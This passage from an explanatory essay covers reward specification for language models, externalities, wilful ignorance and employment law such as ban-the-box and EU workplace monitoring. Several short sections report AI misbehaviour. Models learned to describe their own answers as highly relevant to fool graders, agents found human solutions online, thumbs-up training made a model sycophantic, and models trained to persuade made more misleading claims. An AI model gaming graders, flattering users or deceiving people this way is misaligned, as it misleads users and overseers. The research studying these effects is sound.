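where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a reward for passing tests is the special case with one criterion.

With a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a serious error with easy marks. One of their rubrics concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A formula gives 780 units of bicarbonate, but the reference answer advises only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. With the weights from their experiments, an answer that recommended all 780 at once could still earn up to about half the marks. A blocker, as in FrontierCode, would give that answer zero.

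Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model with different rewards and scored it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with checklists written by physicians.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| An AI grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Checklist written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |
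| Checklist written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three checklist rows, the grader read the whole checklist and gave one mark, which worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. Using the same checklist for every prompt did worse than using a separate one for each, because it left out what each prompt required. HealthBench is itself a set of checklists, so these scores also leave out any criterion that the physicians forgot.

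In a separate comparison, the score was 37.2% both with and without warnings about likely mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model's failures are hard to predict. Some appear only during training. For example, models have learned to describe their own answers as highly relevant, and graders have accepted this claim.

#### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues add criteria to each prompt's rubric during training. Before each update, a language model compares answers from the current model and an earlier version. It lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and removes duplicates. By default, this adds about eight criteria per prompt. The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

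They also prove a limit on how far omitted criteria can distort a single training update. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The gap between the update that the true reward would produce and the one that the rubric produces is then at most

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) × ‖w_I‖₁.

The first factor measures how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its parameters. The second is the total weight of the omitted criteria. If that total is 6 and the method finds a criterion with weight 4, the maximum error falls by two-thirds. This assumes that the grader is accurate and the weights are right. The result also covers only one update, and errors in the same direction can accumulate over many updates.

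The instructions require every new criterion to come from one of the two answers, so the comparison will not reveal advice that both omit, such as calling an ambulance for chest pain, or a false claim that both make. The method therefore helps more with criteria that nobody thought of than with criteria that are hard to check.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) presents a newer method that compares versions of a rubric using artificial pairs of answers, and discourages unnecessary criteria. The method improves each prompt's rubric separately, so the computation required grows with every round. It also relies on a language model that may misjudge what it can't verify, such as complex code. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a simpler improvement. Researchers used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, which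 worked better than using either alone.

### Choosing a remedy

#### Better-informed raters

If raters are guessing, the first remedy is to give them a way to check answers. In the HealthBench experiment, giving graders a reference answer, without a checklist, raised the score from 23.9% to 31.7%. Those graders were language models, so the gain for human raters could be larger or smaller.

At FrontierCode's rate of 40 hours per task, experts would need 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work, to write checklists for the roughly 20,000 medical prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used. A developer could use experts only for questions where a confident wrong answer is both likely and harmful. Experts also disagree. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. Even expert raters cannot see how a piece of advice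 will turn out.

#### Longer-term outcomes

A developer could instead ask users a month later whether the advice had helped. This directly addresses the weakness of the thumbs-up button, but it is slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so results that took six months to collect would often describe a model that OpenAI had already replaced. The effect of the advice is also hard to separate from everything else that happens to a person in a month, and the users who reply may not be typical.

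The easiest long-term measure to collect is whether people keep using the product, but it has the same weakness as the thumbs-up button, because someone who has become dependent on a flattering chatbot will keep using it.

Long-term effects are easier to measure in software, because old projects have a record of what happened next. A developer could have an agent make a change to an old project, then give it the tasks that the human programmers faced afterwards, and reward changes that made those tasks easier. The record is often public, though, which makes cheating easier. METR had to discard several of its 2025 runs because the agent found the human solution online.

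#### More criteria

Adding criteria works if someone can describe what is missing and the grader can recognise it, so it works better for documentation and code style than for the long-term effects of advice. Longer lists of criteria cost more to grade, and the expert rubrics of Rezaei and colleagues already average 18 criteria per prompt. Each added criterion is also one more that the model can appear to meet without meeting it.

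FrontierCode's maintainers look for such loopholes before using a rubric. They write a deliberately bad solution and try to make it pass, then write a valid but unusual one and see whether it fails. This takes time but needs no new technology, and the internet provider could test its pay formula the same way.

#### Leaving a measurable criterion unrewarded

As in the multitask model, it is sometimes best not to reward an easily measured criterion at all. The GPT-4o episode suggests that rewarding immediate approval can make a model less candid, so OpenAI could have left thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings out of the reward and used them only to find problems. This would have removed a useful training signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

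This remedy fails if a company then uses the unrewarded measure to decide which version to release. If it trains ten versions and launches the one with the most thumbs-up ratings, it is still selecting for flattery, though less strongly than if it had trained on those ratings. The final decision needs evidence that flattery can't easily improve, such as an evaluation of sycophancy or the judgement of expert testers.

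Leaving tests out of the reward for code would usually be a mistake, because readable code that doesn't work is of little use. A developer can keep the tests as a minimum requirement and have maintainers review a sample of the patches that pass.

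## Criteria the designer does not care about

An operations director at an internet provider leaves callers' time on hold out of her targets, although the phone system already records it. The wait is a real loss, but the callers bear most of it.

Lack of care takes different forms, and each leaves something different in the specification.

| What the designer does | Example at the provider | What stands in for the criterion |
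|---|---|---|
| Leaves a cost with outsiders | Callers wait on hold | The designer's own gain, such as labour cost per call, as if it were everyone's |
| Professes a value but doesn't reward it | The annual report promises to put customers first | A token measure that changes nobody's pay |
| Avoids finding out | Nobody asks what happened to customers who gave up waiting | No measure at all |

### Costs that fall on outsiders

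Economists call the callers' lost time an externality. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the idea to AI systems that affect people without their consent and without compensating them. It distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, where its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects. A directly aligned system can still do a lot of harm.

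In two of their examples, Mark builds the same recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In one, he is dismayed, because he set too narrow a goal and did not foresee the side effect. In the other, he finds out about the polarisation and changes nothing. The reward and the harm are the same in both, so nobody could tell from the code whether he left out polarisation through ignorance or lack of care, and the best evidence is how he responds when he learns of the harm.

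In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) use the term wilful indifference for cases where a system's creators knowingly let it cause widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit or influence. In one of their stories, a company's automated tests show that the company gains users when users create problems for each other that only its product can solve. Some employees object but can't persuade the leadership while the company is making so much money.

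Invented figures for the support desk show how large the gap can be. Suppose the provider receives 600 calls a day, each staff member costs $180 a day, and the average wait in minutes is 300 divided by the number of staff. Each minute on hold costs the caller 30 cents' worth of time and the provider 10 cents in lost business, because some annoyed customers eventually leave.

| Staff | Average wait | Wages | Provider's loss from waiting | Callers' loss | Total |
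|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | $1,800 | $1,800 | $5,400 | $9,000 |
| 14 | 21 minutes | $2,520 | $1,286 | $3,857 | $7,663 |
| 20 | 15 minutes | $3,600 | $900 | $2,700 | $7,200 |

The provider's own costs are lowest with 10 staff. Hiring another 10 would cost it $900 a day and save callers $2,700. The combined cost to the provider and callers is lowest with 20 staff. Callers would still wait 15 minutes, but reducing the wait further would cost the provider more than it would save callers. Korinek and Balwit make the same point about an AI system that displaces some jobs but creates a great deal of value. Social alignment requires the right balance of benefits and costs, and that balance seldom eliminates the costs.

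### The case for leaving outsiders out

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of such omissions in a 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that an executive works for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the firm's interests justify is spending other people's money. In effect, he taxes owners, customers or employees and decides how to spend the money, though nobody elected him. He may also do it badly, since running a company doesn't teach him how to solve social problems.

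On this view, legislators decide how much protection outsiders should have, and firms pursue profit under the resulting laws and taxes. A charge of 30 cents for each minute on hold would lead the provider to hire 20 people, even if it cared no more about callers than before. The director would also be easier to hold to account, because a director who has to balance the interests of callers, staff, owners and the town can defend almost any result as a compromise.

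Some losses to outsiders should not count against a designer. Korinek and Balwit give the example of two corporations with competing AI systems. When one improves its system, the other loses customers, but society accepts this as long as consumers benefit and the firms obey the law. If the designers had to count their rivals' losses, they would have less reason to improve their systems.

This defence is weak because it relies on protections that are often missing. Korinek and Balwit describe how laws can fall behind technology. When surveillance took a lot of labour, governments reserved it for a few important targets, and a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI greatly reduced the labour required before the law caught up. Countries also compete, which discourages each of them from restricting its own developers.

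Enforcement is usually incomplete even where a rule exists. If only a third of callers claimed their 30 cents, a minute on hold would cost the provider 20 cents in total, and it would hire 14 people instead of 20. The provider could also lobby against the charge or keep hold times secret so that nobody proposed one.

Friedman expected firms to respect ethical custom as well as the law, and to compete without deception or fraud. But Korinek and Balwit point out that informal norms affect organisations only through the people in them. A salesperson may refuse to lie about a product even when lying would be profitable. If the firm replaces her with a language model trained to sell, it loses that protection unless the training also discourages lying.

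### Professed values that nobody rewards

A company that promises to put customers first may want a figure to support the claim. The director could give hold time a 1% weight in her bonus, which would be too small to influence her, or set a target of 45 minutes when the average wait is 30, which she could hardly miss. Either would let the company say that it measures hold time. Such measures would suit the hypocritical managers Kerr describes, who claim to want one thing while using rewards to get another.

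A measure that doesn't affect pay isn't necessarily just for show, because held-out measures don't affect pay either. The difference is whether anyone acts on a bad result. If hold times have doubled and nobody can name a decision that changed as a result, the measure is probably just for show.

In AI training, a developer can state a value in the prompt and leave it out of the reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Their prompts included instructions to be truthful, but training rewarded them only for winning over an audience.

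The model wrote two pitches for each product, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different life stories, each of whom chose one pitch. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the pitch that the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They then had GPT-4o compare new messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and news stories, and flag any harmful or misleading messages. The results below are for the second version.

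| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

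In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78. Populist language in the campaign statements also rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different version of the training. The version that raised Llama's sales by 6.3% raised misleading pitches by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise is only a change from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The election figures combine results from two models. The largest effect does come from a single model and method, with Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripling from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49 while it won 57.5% of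 its contests.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated audiences described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models again became more persuasive. Misleading sales pitches rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%, but false election statements did not increase on average. On social media, false posts increased in only one of the four combinations of model and training method. So the evidence is stronger for exaggerated marketing and populism than for false news.

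El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches. The trained model's pitch won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, so the gain in persuasion carried over to people. It is less clear whether training on human choices would produce as much deception. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, and a customer can return a case that turns out not to be silicone.

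Llama's social media posts became more accurate, although nobody had rewarded accuracy. A reward for winning makes a model's honesty depend on what the audience likes, so it does not always make the model less honest. Instructing the model to be truthful did not prevent this dependence.

El and Zou also encountered one of the protections that Friedman's argument depends on. When they tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected it. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement.

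### Choosing not to know

Korinek and Balwit observe that an operator may not know about a harm and may have too little incentive to find out. Psychologists and economists have studied a related behaviour, wilful ignorance, in which people avoid information about how their choices affect others.

Dana, Weber and Kuang designed the standard experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). In the basic version, a participant chooses either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. In the hidden version, participants see only their own payoffs. The stranger's payoffs may be the same as in the basic version, or they may be swapped, so that taking $6 is also better for the stranger. Participants can find out for free by clicking a button.

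*Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* reports that 26% of participants made the selfish choice when they could see both payoffs. In the hidden version, 63% did, and only 56% clicked the button to reveal the other person's payoff. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who behave fairly when the consequences are obvious do so mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

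Later studies confirm the effect but suggest that it is usually smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Of these participants, 40% avoided easily available information, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. The difference in the original experiment was 37 points.

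The rate of willful ignorance also varies widely. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, with a median of 44%. In the experiment in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, about two-thirds of participants stayed ignorant. But Grossman and Hua also list studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some involving donations.

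People sometimes avoid information for reasons other than wanting to act selfishly. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* reports a large study in which 22.5% of participants ignored the information when dividing money between themselves and a charity. Almost as many, 20.4%, ignored it when their own money was not at stake and they had to choose between fairness and efficiency for others. Some may have wanted to avoid a difficult decision, and others may not have been paying attention. Grossman and Hua think inattention could explain a sizable share of the ignorance in these experiments.

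These games involve individuals and a few dollars, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often companies avoid information. The finding about defaults is more useful to a designer. In one of Grossman's experiments, far fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to see the information, and fewer still when they saw it unless they opted out. The provider could apply this by automatically sending the director a monthly report on customers who gave up waiting. Vu also suggests avoiding strong moral language, which may make people defensive and so less willing to look, but notes that this needs more systematic testing.

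#### Research on children at Meta

A company also has a reason to avoid information, because its own research can become evidence against it. In September 2025, the Washington Post reported allegations by current and former Meta employees that the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said the lawyers began doing this after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research in 2021 about harm to teenagers. The employees had given documents to Congress, and two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee.

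In one disputed case, a teenager said during an interview with his family in Germany that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said that his boss ordered the recording and written notes of this claim deleted.

Meta denied suppressing research and said the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues related to its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including studies of young people's safety and well-being. On the deletion, it said privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent.

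The number of studies doesn't address the main allegation, which is about what lawyers removed from studies and which questions they stopped researchers from asking. The privacy rules are a more relevant reply. If they required the deletion, the cause was a legal barrier. But a company could delete a child's personal data, still record that a family had reported an adult approaching the child, and then investigate by lawful means. To distinguish a legal barrier from a lack of care, an outsider would need the rejected proposals, the drafts with the lawyers' changes, and evidence of what Meta did next about such approaches.

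### Changing what the designer stands to lose

Better measurement does not help when the designer does not care about a criterion, because the designer has no reason to use it. El and Zou's automatic check for misleading sales pitches agreed with human judgement in 18 of 20 test cases. A seller could already add this check to the reward, but would lose money if misleading pitches sell more. A remedy has to change the designer's interests or let someone else help decide what the goal includes.

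| Remedy | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The designer pays for harm to others | Each victim loses too little to sue, or can't prove the cause |
| Disclosure rules | Customers, investors and regulators learn of the harm | Nobody can respond, or the designer has never measured it |
| Outside audit | Someone else decides what to look for | The auditor depends on the designer for fees or access |
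| A say for affected people | Those who bear the cost help to set the specification | They have no real vote, or are too many or too young to take part |

Liability can make ignorance more attractive if it applies only to harm that a company knew about. Suppose a safety study costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a serious harm that would cost $20 million to fix. If the company doesn't fix the harm, its victims can sue for $50 million. The study and any repair cost $7 million on average. If courts award damages only when the company knew, it can avoid all of these costs by not doing the study. If they award damages whether it knew or not, skipping the study costs $15 million on average, so the study is worth doing. But if victims would win less than about 47% of the time, the company again does better to skip it.

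Public opinion can create the same problem as the law. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment in which people received less blame for a harmful choice if they made it in ignorance.

A tax avoids the need for victims to sue. Korinek and Balwit recommend taxes for activities that are harmful in excess but too useful to ban, and bans for uses of AI that society considers too harmful to allow. But setting a tax requires putting a price on the harm, which is much easier for the time callers spend on hold than for political polarisation.

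Disclosure rules work only if someone can act on the information. Published hold times would help a new customer choose between providers, but not someone with 20 months left on a contract. Requiring a company to publish whatever research it has would also discourage it from doing any, so it is better to require particular measurements. Korinek and Balwit propose impact assessments for AI, modelled on the environmental assessments that governments require before building a highway or an airport. These could be compulsory for government projects and for systems with broad effects on society.

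An outside auditor can check whether the disclosures are true, and AI may sometimes make this easier. Korinek and Balwit note that it is easier to test an algorithm for bias than to establish whether the individual loan officers it replaces are biased. An auditor could similarly check a random sample of an AI sales system's pitches against the product descriptions. The auditor should keep the exact test secret, because a seller who trained the model on it might get pitches that pass without being accurate. The auditor also needs a guaranteed right to see the system and should not have to fear losing the contract after a bad report.

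Giving affected people a say goes further, because it changes who the designer is. Customers could elect a panel that had to approve the support desk's targets. A panel that can only give advice may become another token measure. Korinek and Balwit observe that smaller groups generally agree more easily, so a panel should work better for the customers of one company than for everyone a social network affects. Children in virtual reality would need someone to represent them.

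The simplest remedy for callers on hold is probably an automatic credit of 30 cents a minute on their next bill. The provider's log would supply the wait times, so no caller would have to file a claim. But an auditor would have to start checking the log, because the provider would now save money by under-recording the wait.

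## Facts about workers and applicants that the law keeps from employers

The operations director at the internet provider could add hold time to her own targets tomorrow, but she can't lawfully take the wristband readings that would show her staff's stress. She may use sick days instead, because they tend to correlate with stress. Legal barriers usually produce proxies in this way, because the employer still wants to act on the fact and so uses a permitted correlate.

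How much room the employer has depends on what the law restricts.

| What the law restricts | Example | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the fact | An EU employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices | Guess from other data |
| Using the fact | A US employer who meets an applicant may notice their race, but may not base the decision on it | Use it secretly, or use something that goes with it |
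| How closely to watch | A French warehouse may record each scan, but may not keep every detail for a month without good reason | Use a shorter or less detailed record |

Banning employers from collecting a fact is easier to enforce than banning them from using it, because an inspector can look for the means of collection, such as a wristband or a question on a form. To enforce a ban on use, someone has to show why the employer made a decision.

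### How a correlate takes over

Suppose a warehouse manager won't hire anyone with a criminal record. She has 100 applicants from the north side of town, 10 of whom have records, and 100 from the south side, 30 of whom do. As long as the application form asks about records, she rejects those 40 people, and the other 160 compete on equal terms.

A new law then makes her wait until after the interview to ask about records. Each interview costs her $60, so finding one candidate she is willing to hire costs about $67 on the north side and $86 on the south side. If she has 40 jobs to fill, she saves money by interviewing only northsiders. The 70 southsiders without records then get no interview, because finding a candidate on their side costs $19 more. Northsiders with records now get interviews, but she won't hire them unless meeting them changes her mind, as supporters of such laws hope it will.

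If she had 150 jobs to fill, she would have to interview people from both sides, whatever she guessed about them. Employers are therefore likely to rely most on a correlate in place of the hidden fact when applicants are plentiful, the correlate predicts that fact well, and learning it later is expensive.

Hiring software can make the same substitution without anyone intending it. If past managers rejected people with criminal records, a model that learns from their decisions can predict the rejections from addresses or gaps in employment, even if the developer has removed those records from the data.

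### Laws that delay questions about criminal records

"Ban the box" laws remove the criminal-record checkbox found on many American job application forms. By 2021, 37 states and 150 cities and counties had adopted some version (Kaestner and Wang, 2024, *Ban-the-Box Laws*). Most of these laws only delay the question. About a third of the jurisdictions make employers wait until they have chosen finalists or made a conditional offer before checking an applicant's background.

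#### The experiment in New Jersey and New York City

Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested what happens when employers can no longer ask about criminal records on job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there. They gave the applicants typically Black or typically white names and randomly gave some of them a felony conviction.

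Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

This is good evidence that employers treated race as a sign of a criminal record once they could no longer ask about one. Agan and Starr assigned the names at random. They also followed employers that had never asked the question, which helps rule out other changes during the same months as the cause. But they measured callbacks rather than hires, and only for young men applying to certain kinds of employer.

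The overall effect on real Black applicants also depends on how many have records. Starr pointed out in Mother Jones' *“Ban the Box” Helps Ex-Cons Find Work, but May Hurt Prospects* (2016) that applicants with records did get more callbacks once the box was gone. If enough Black applicants had records, their gains could outweigh the losses of those without.

#### Employment across the country

Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of “Ban the Box”*, studied employment instead. They compared places that had adopted a ban-the-box law with places that had not, mainly using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. They estimated that the laws reduced employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. A working-paper version, *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled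 Workers?*, also reported a fall of 2.3 percentage points for similar Hispanic men.

Splinter's *A major policy to help people with criminal records get jobs* reports that older, low-skilled Black men and highly educated Black women were more likely to have jobs after the laws took effect. That fits the idea that employers were guessing from age, sex, education and race together.

Doleac called for the repeal of ban-the-box laws in *Does "Ban the Box" Do More Harm Than Good?* (2016). The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for these laws, replied in *Racial Profiling in Hiring* that this blames the reform for discrimination by employers. The group is right that employers are at fault, since rejecting someone because of their race was already illegal. But legislators who can't stop the discrimination still have to take it into account. Agan and Starr, in *Ban the Box, Criminal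 Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, suggested combining the laws with stronger enforcement, which they admitted has historically been difficult, or with larger tax credits for hiring people with records. If the credits were large enough that employers no longer minded a record, employers would have no reason to guess who has one.

#### Later studies

Later work has weakened the case that these laws reduced employment. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) found that Doleac and Hansen had recorded some of the laws incorrectly. After correcting the errors, they got similar results from the Current Population Survey but no clear effect from another government survey, the American Community Survey. The difference between the two surveys' estimates was too large to be explained by chance.

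Kaestner and Wang extended the analysis to 2019, by which time 68% of men aged 25 to 34 without a four-year degree lived somewhere with one of these laws. They found that employment among young Black men fell by three to four percentage points between 2004 and 2014, close to the earlier estimate, but rose by two points between 2014 and 2019. Over the whole period, they estimated a fall of two points, which could easily be due to chance.

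They give two possible reasons for the change. Unemployment was lower in the later years, so employers may have been less free to pass people over, like the warehouse manager with 150 jobs to fill. Or the earlier result may be spurious. It came largely from laws that covered only state government jobs, and changing the application forms for so few jobs is unlikely to have had such a large effect on young Black men's employment overall.

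The laws may also be too weak to have much effect. Kaestner and Wang cite a 2016 survey of businesses in Minneapolis and St Paul, in which 21% still asked about records despite the law and another 23% had replaced the question with a warning about background checks. They also cite evidence that 40% to 60% of employers are willing to hire people with records anyway.

They conclude that the laws have neither helped nor harmed. The claim of no harm is harder to support, because their estimates are also consistent with a modest loss, and errors in matching the laws to where people live would make any effect look smaller. Employment figures for Black men as a whole would also miss any shift of jobs from those without records to those with records, because the total would stay the same.

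Studies of the people the laws are meant to help also have conflicting results. Craigie (2020) found that people with convictions got more public-sector jobs, while Rose's study of Seattle, where the law also covered private employers, found little effect on their employment or earnings. HR Dive describes a 2016 study by Shoag and Veuger in which employment rose in high-crime areas but women's opportunities shrank. They also found that employers asked for more experience after the laws passed. Employers may legally ask for experience, and people who have been in prison tend to have less of it.

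The evidence is strong that employers use records when they can see them, and fairly strong that some use race instead when they can't. Whether this has reduced Black men's employment nationally is unsettled. An employer that removes a question can see how its own screening changed by comparing who reached the interview stage before and after.

### Degrees in place of ability tests

Some economists think a similar substitution helps to explain why so many American jobs require a degree. Their explanation starts with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. Duke Power had kept Black workers at its North Carolina plant in the labouring department, which paid the least. On the day in 1965 when the ban on job discrimination took effect, the company began to require two aptitude tests, as well as a high school diploma, from anyone it hired into the other departments. The Court ruled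 that a requirement that excludes many more Black applicants than white ones is unlawful unless it relates to the job, even if the employer does not intend to discriminate.

O'Keefe and Vedder argued in *Griggs v. Duke Power: Implications for College Credentialing* (2008) that employers became afraid to test applicants and turned to college degrees as a safer sign of ability. This is plausible, because testing creates a list of scores that a rejected applicant's lawyer can sort by race. An employer that asks for a degree instead relies on the college's selection, which the student pays for.

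In 1981, the federal government settled a lawsuit by agreeing to drop its main exam for entry-level professional jobs, which Black and Hispanic applicants passed much less often than other applicants. Under the settlement, agencies could hire graduates directly if their college grades were high enough. Grades partly replaced the exam, although most people who took it had been to college.

The main objection is that the Court struck down the diploma requirement along with the tests. It noted that in 1960, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. A degree requirement must meet the same legal standard as a test, so a careful lawyer would not have recommended it as a safe alternative. Employers may still have thought it safer, or noticed that applicants seldom challenged degree requirements in court.

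Katz and Murphy (1992) found that the extra pay graduates earned fell during most of the 1970s and rose sharply in the 1980s. If employers had rushed to replace tests with degrees after 1971, one might expect it to have risen straight away. But the number of graduates was growing fast in the 1970s, which would push their pay down and could have hidden any extra demand.

A degree also shows things that an ability test doesn't, such as the persistence to finish four years of work. Employers might have wanted graduates for that reason whatever the Court had decided, and new technology probably increased demand for them too. Settling the dispute would require knowing which employers dropped their tests because of the ruling, and whether they raised their degree requirements more than employers that had never used tests. The claim probably holds for some employers, but without that comparison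 it is unproven as an explanation for the spread of degree requirements.

The Court allowed employers to use tests but said they "must measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". A power company could, for example, ask applicants to read a gauge or repair a pump.

### Limits on watching people at work

#### Emotions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. It doesn't cover physical states such as tiredness, so a haulage firm may use AI to detect when a driver is getting drowsy.

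According to the European Commission's guidelines on the Act, a call centre may not track its staff's anger through webcams and voice recognition, but the ban does not prevent it from tracking its customers' anger. Under the same guidelines, the exception for medical and safety uses does not cover general monitoring of stress. In the EU, then, the support desk's director could not have AI read stress from the wristbands, but she could count each agent's angry callers. That count would be a poor substitute for measuring stress, since it would partly depend on who happened to get the calls about double billing.

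#### App-based work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. It bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data about them when they are neither working nor offering to work. Platforms must also explain how their algorithms manage people, and a human must make or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions (*A window of opportunity at risk*, Internet Policy Review).

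Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law, and many look likely to be late. In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech government had published a draft law but expected its main provisions to start only on 1 January 2027. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, an undated guide, reports that Hungary had taken no steps. A platform that works in several countries therefore has to check each country's law as well as the general data protection law, the GDPR, which already applies throughout the EU.

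#### Amazon's warehouses in France

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they handle. In December 2023, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's logistics company €32 million, mostly over how it used these records. In *Employee monitoring* (2024), CNIL objected to three indicators and to how long Amazon kept the data. Reuters reported in *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* that Amazon said the findings were factually wrong and appealed.

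On 23 December 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, cut Amazon's GDPR fine over warehouse monitoring from €32 million to €15 million (PPC Land, *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*).

| What Amazon did | CNIL | Council of State |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last one | Unlawful | Lawful |
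| Flagged a scanner that had been idle for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Flagged shorter gaps in scanning | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Kept all the quality and productivity indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Accounts written before the ruling often cite the three indicators as examples of illegal monitoring, which is now out of date. CNIL had argued that workers might have to justify every pause, but the court considered the indicators narrower than that. The first was meant to catch storage mistakes and didn't set a pace, the second ignored short pauses, and the third covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks.

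Amazon lost on data storage because it couldn't show why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days. CNIL had suggested that real-time data and weekly figures for each worker would be enough to assign work, assess people and decide who needed training. The ruling makes employers responsible for justifying what they store, so those who want to keep detailed records should write down what each one is for and when they will delete it.

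### What these laws protect

These laws protect privacy, dignity and fair access, which are themselves criteria because they affect how good a workplace is. An employer may see the laws only as obstacles to a better specification, and one that thinks only about output will probably omit these criteria. In the Amazon case, CNIL objected that the scanners put several thousand people under continuous pressure. Having to account for every pause makes a worker's job worse, even if nobody ever punishes her for pausing.

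People with criminal records lose fair access to work partly because many employers make the same choice. One warehouse that turns away everyone with a record does limited harm, because those applicants can apply elsewhere. If every employer in town does it, someone with a ten-year-old conviction may never work again, and the whole town suffers if he returns to crime. Kaestner and Wang cite an estimate that 46% of unemployed American men have been convicted by the age of 35. HR Dive mentions a study that found fewer repeat offences in Honolulu after Hawaii passed its law in 1998.

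Some of these laws also keep employers from relying on bad measurements. The AI Act's preamble raises doubts about the science behind emotion recognition, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Even if the director could lawfully collect the wristband readings, they might mostly reflect physical exertion, such as climbing stairs, rather than emotion.

Under these laws, employers spend longer on hiring, and some applicants can't show a fact in their favour. Cato Institute's *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, a brief on Doleac and Hansen's paper, cites research in which drug tests, credit histories and similar information helped Black applicants find jobs, because the best candidates could prove that they didn't fit an employer's assumptions. A law that hides a fact to protect one group may therefore need another measure to protect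 the people who would have gained from showing it.

### Lawful choices for the employer

#### Measuring the result

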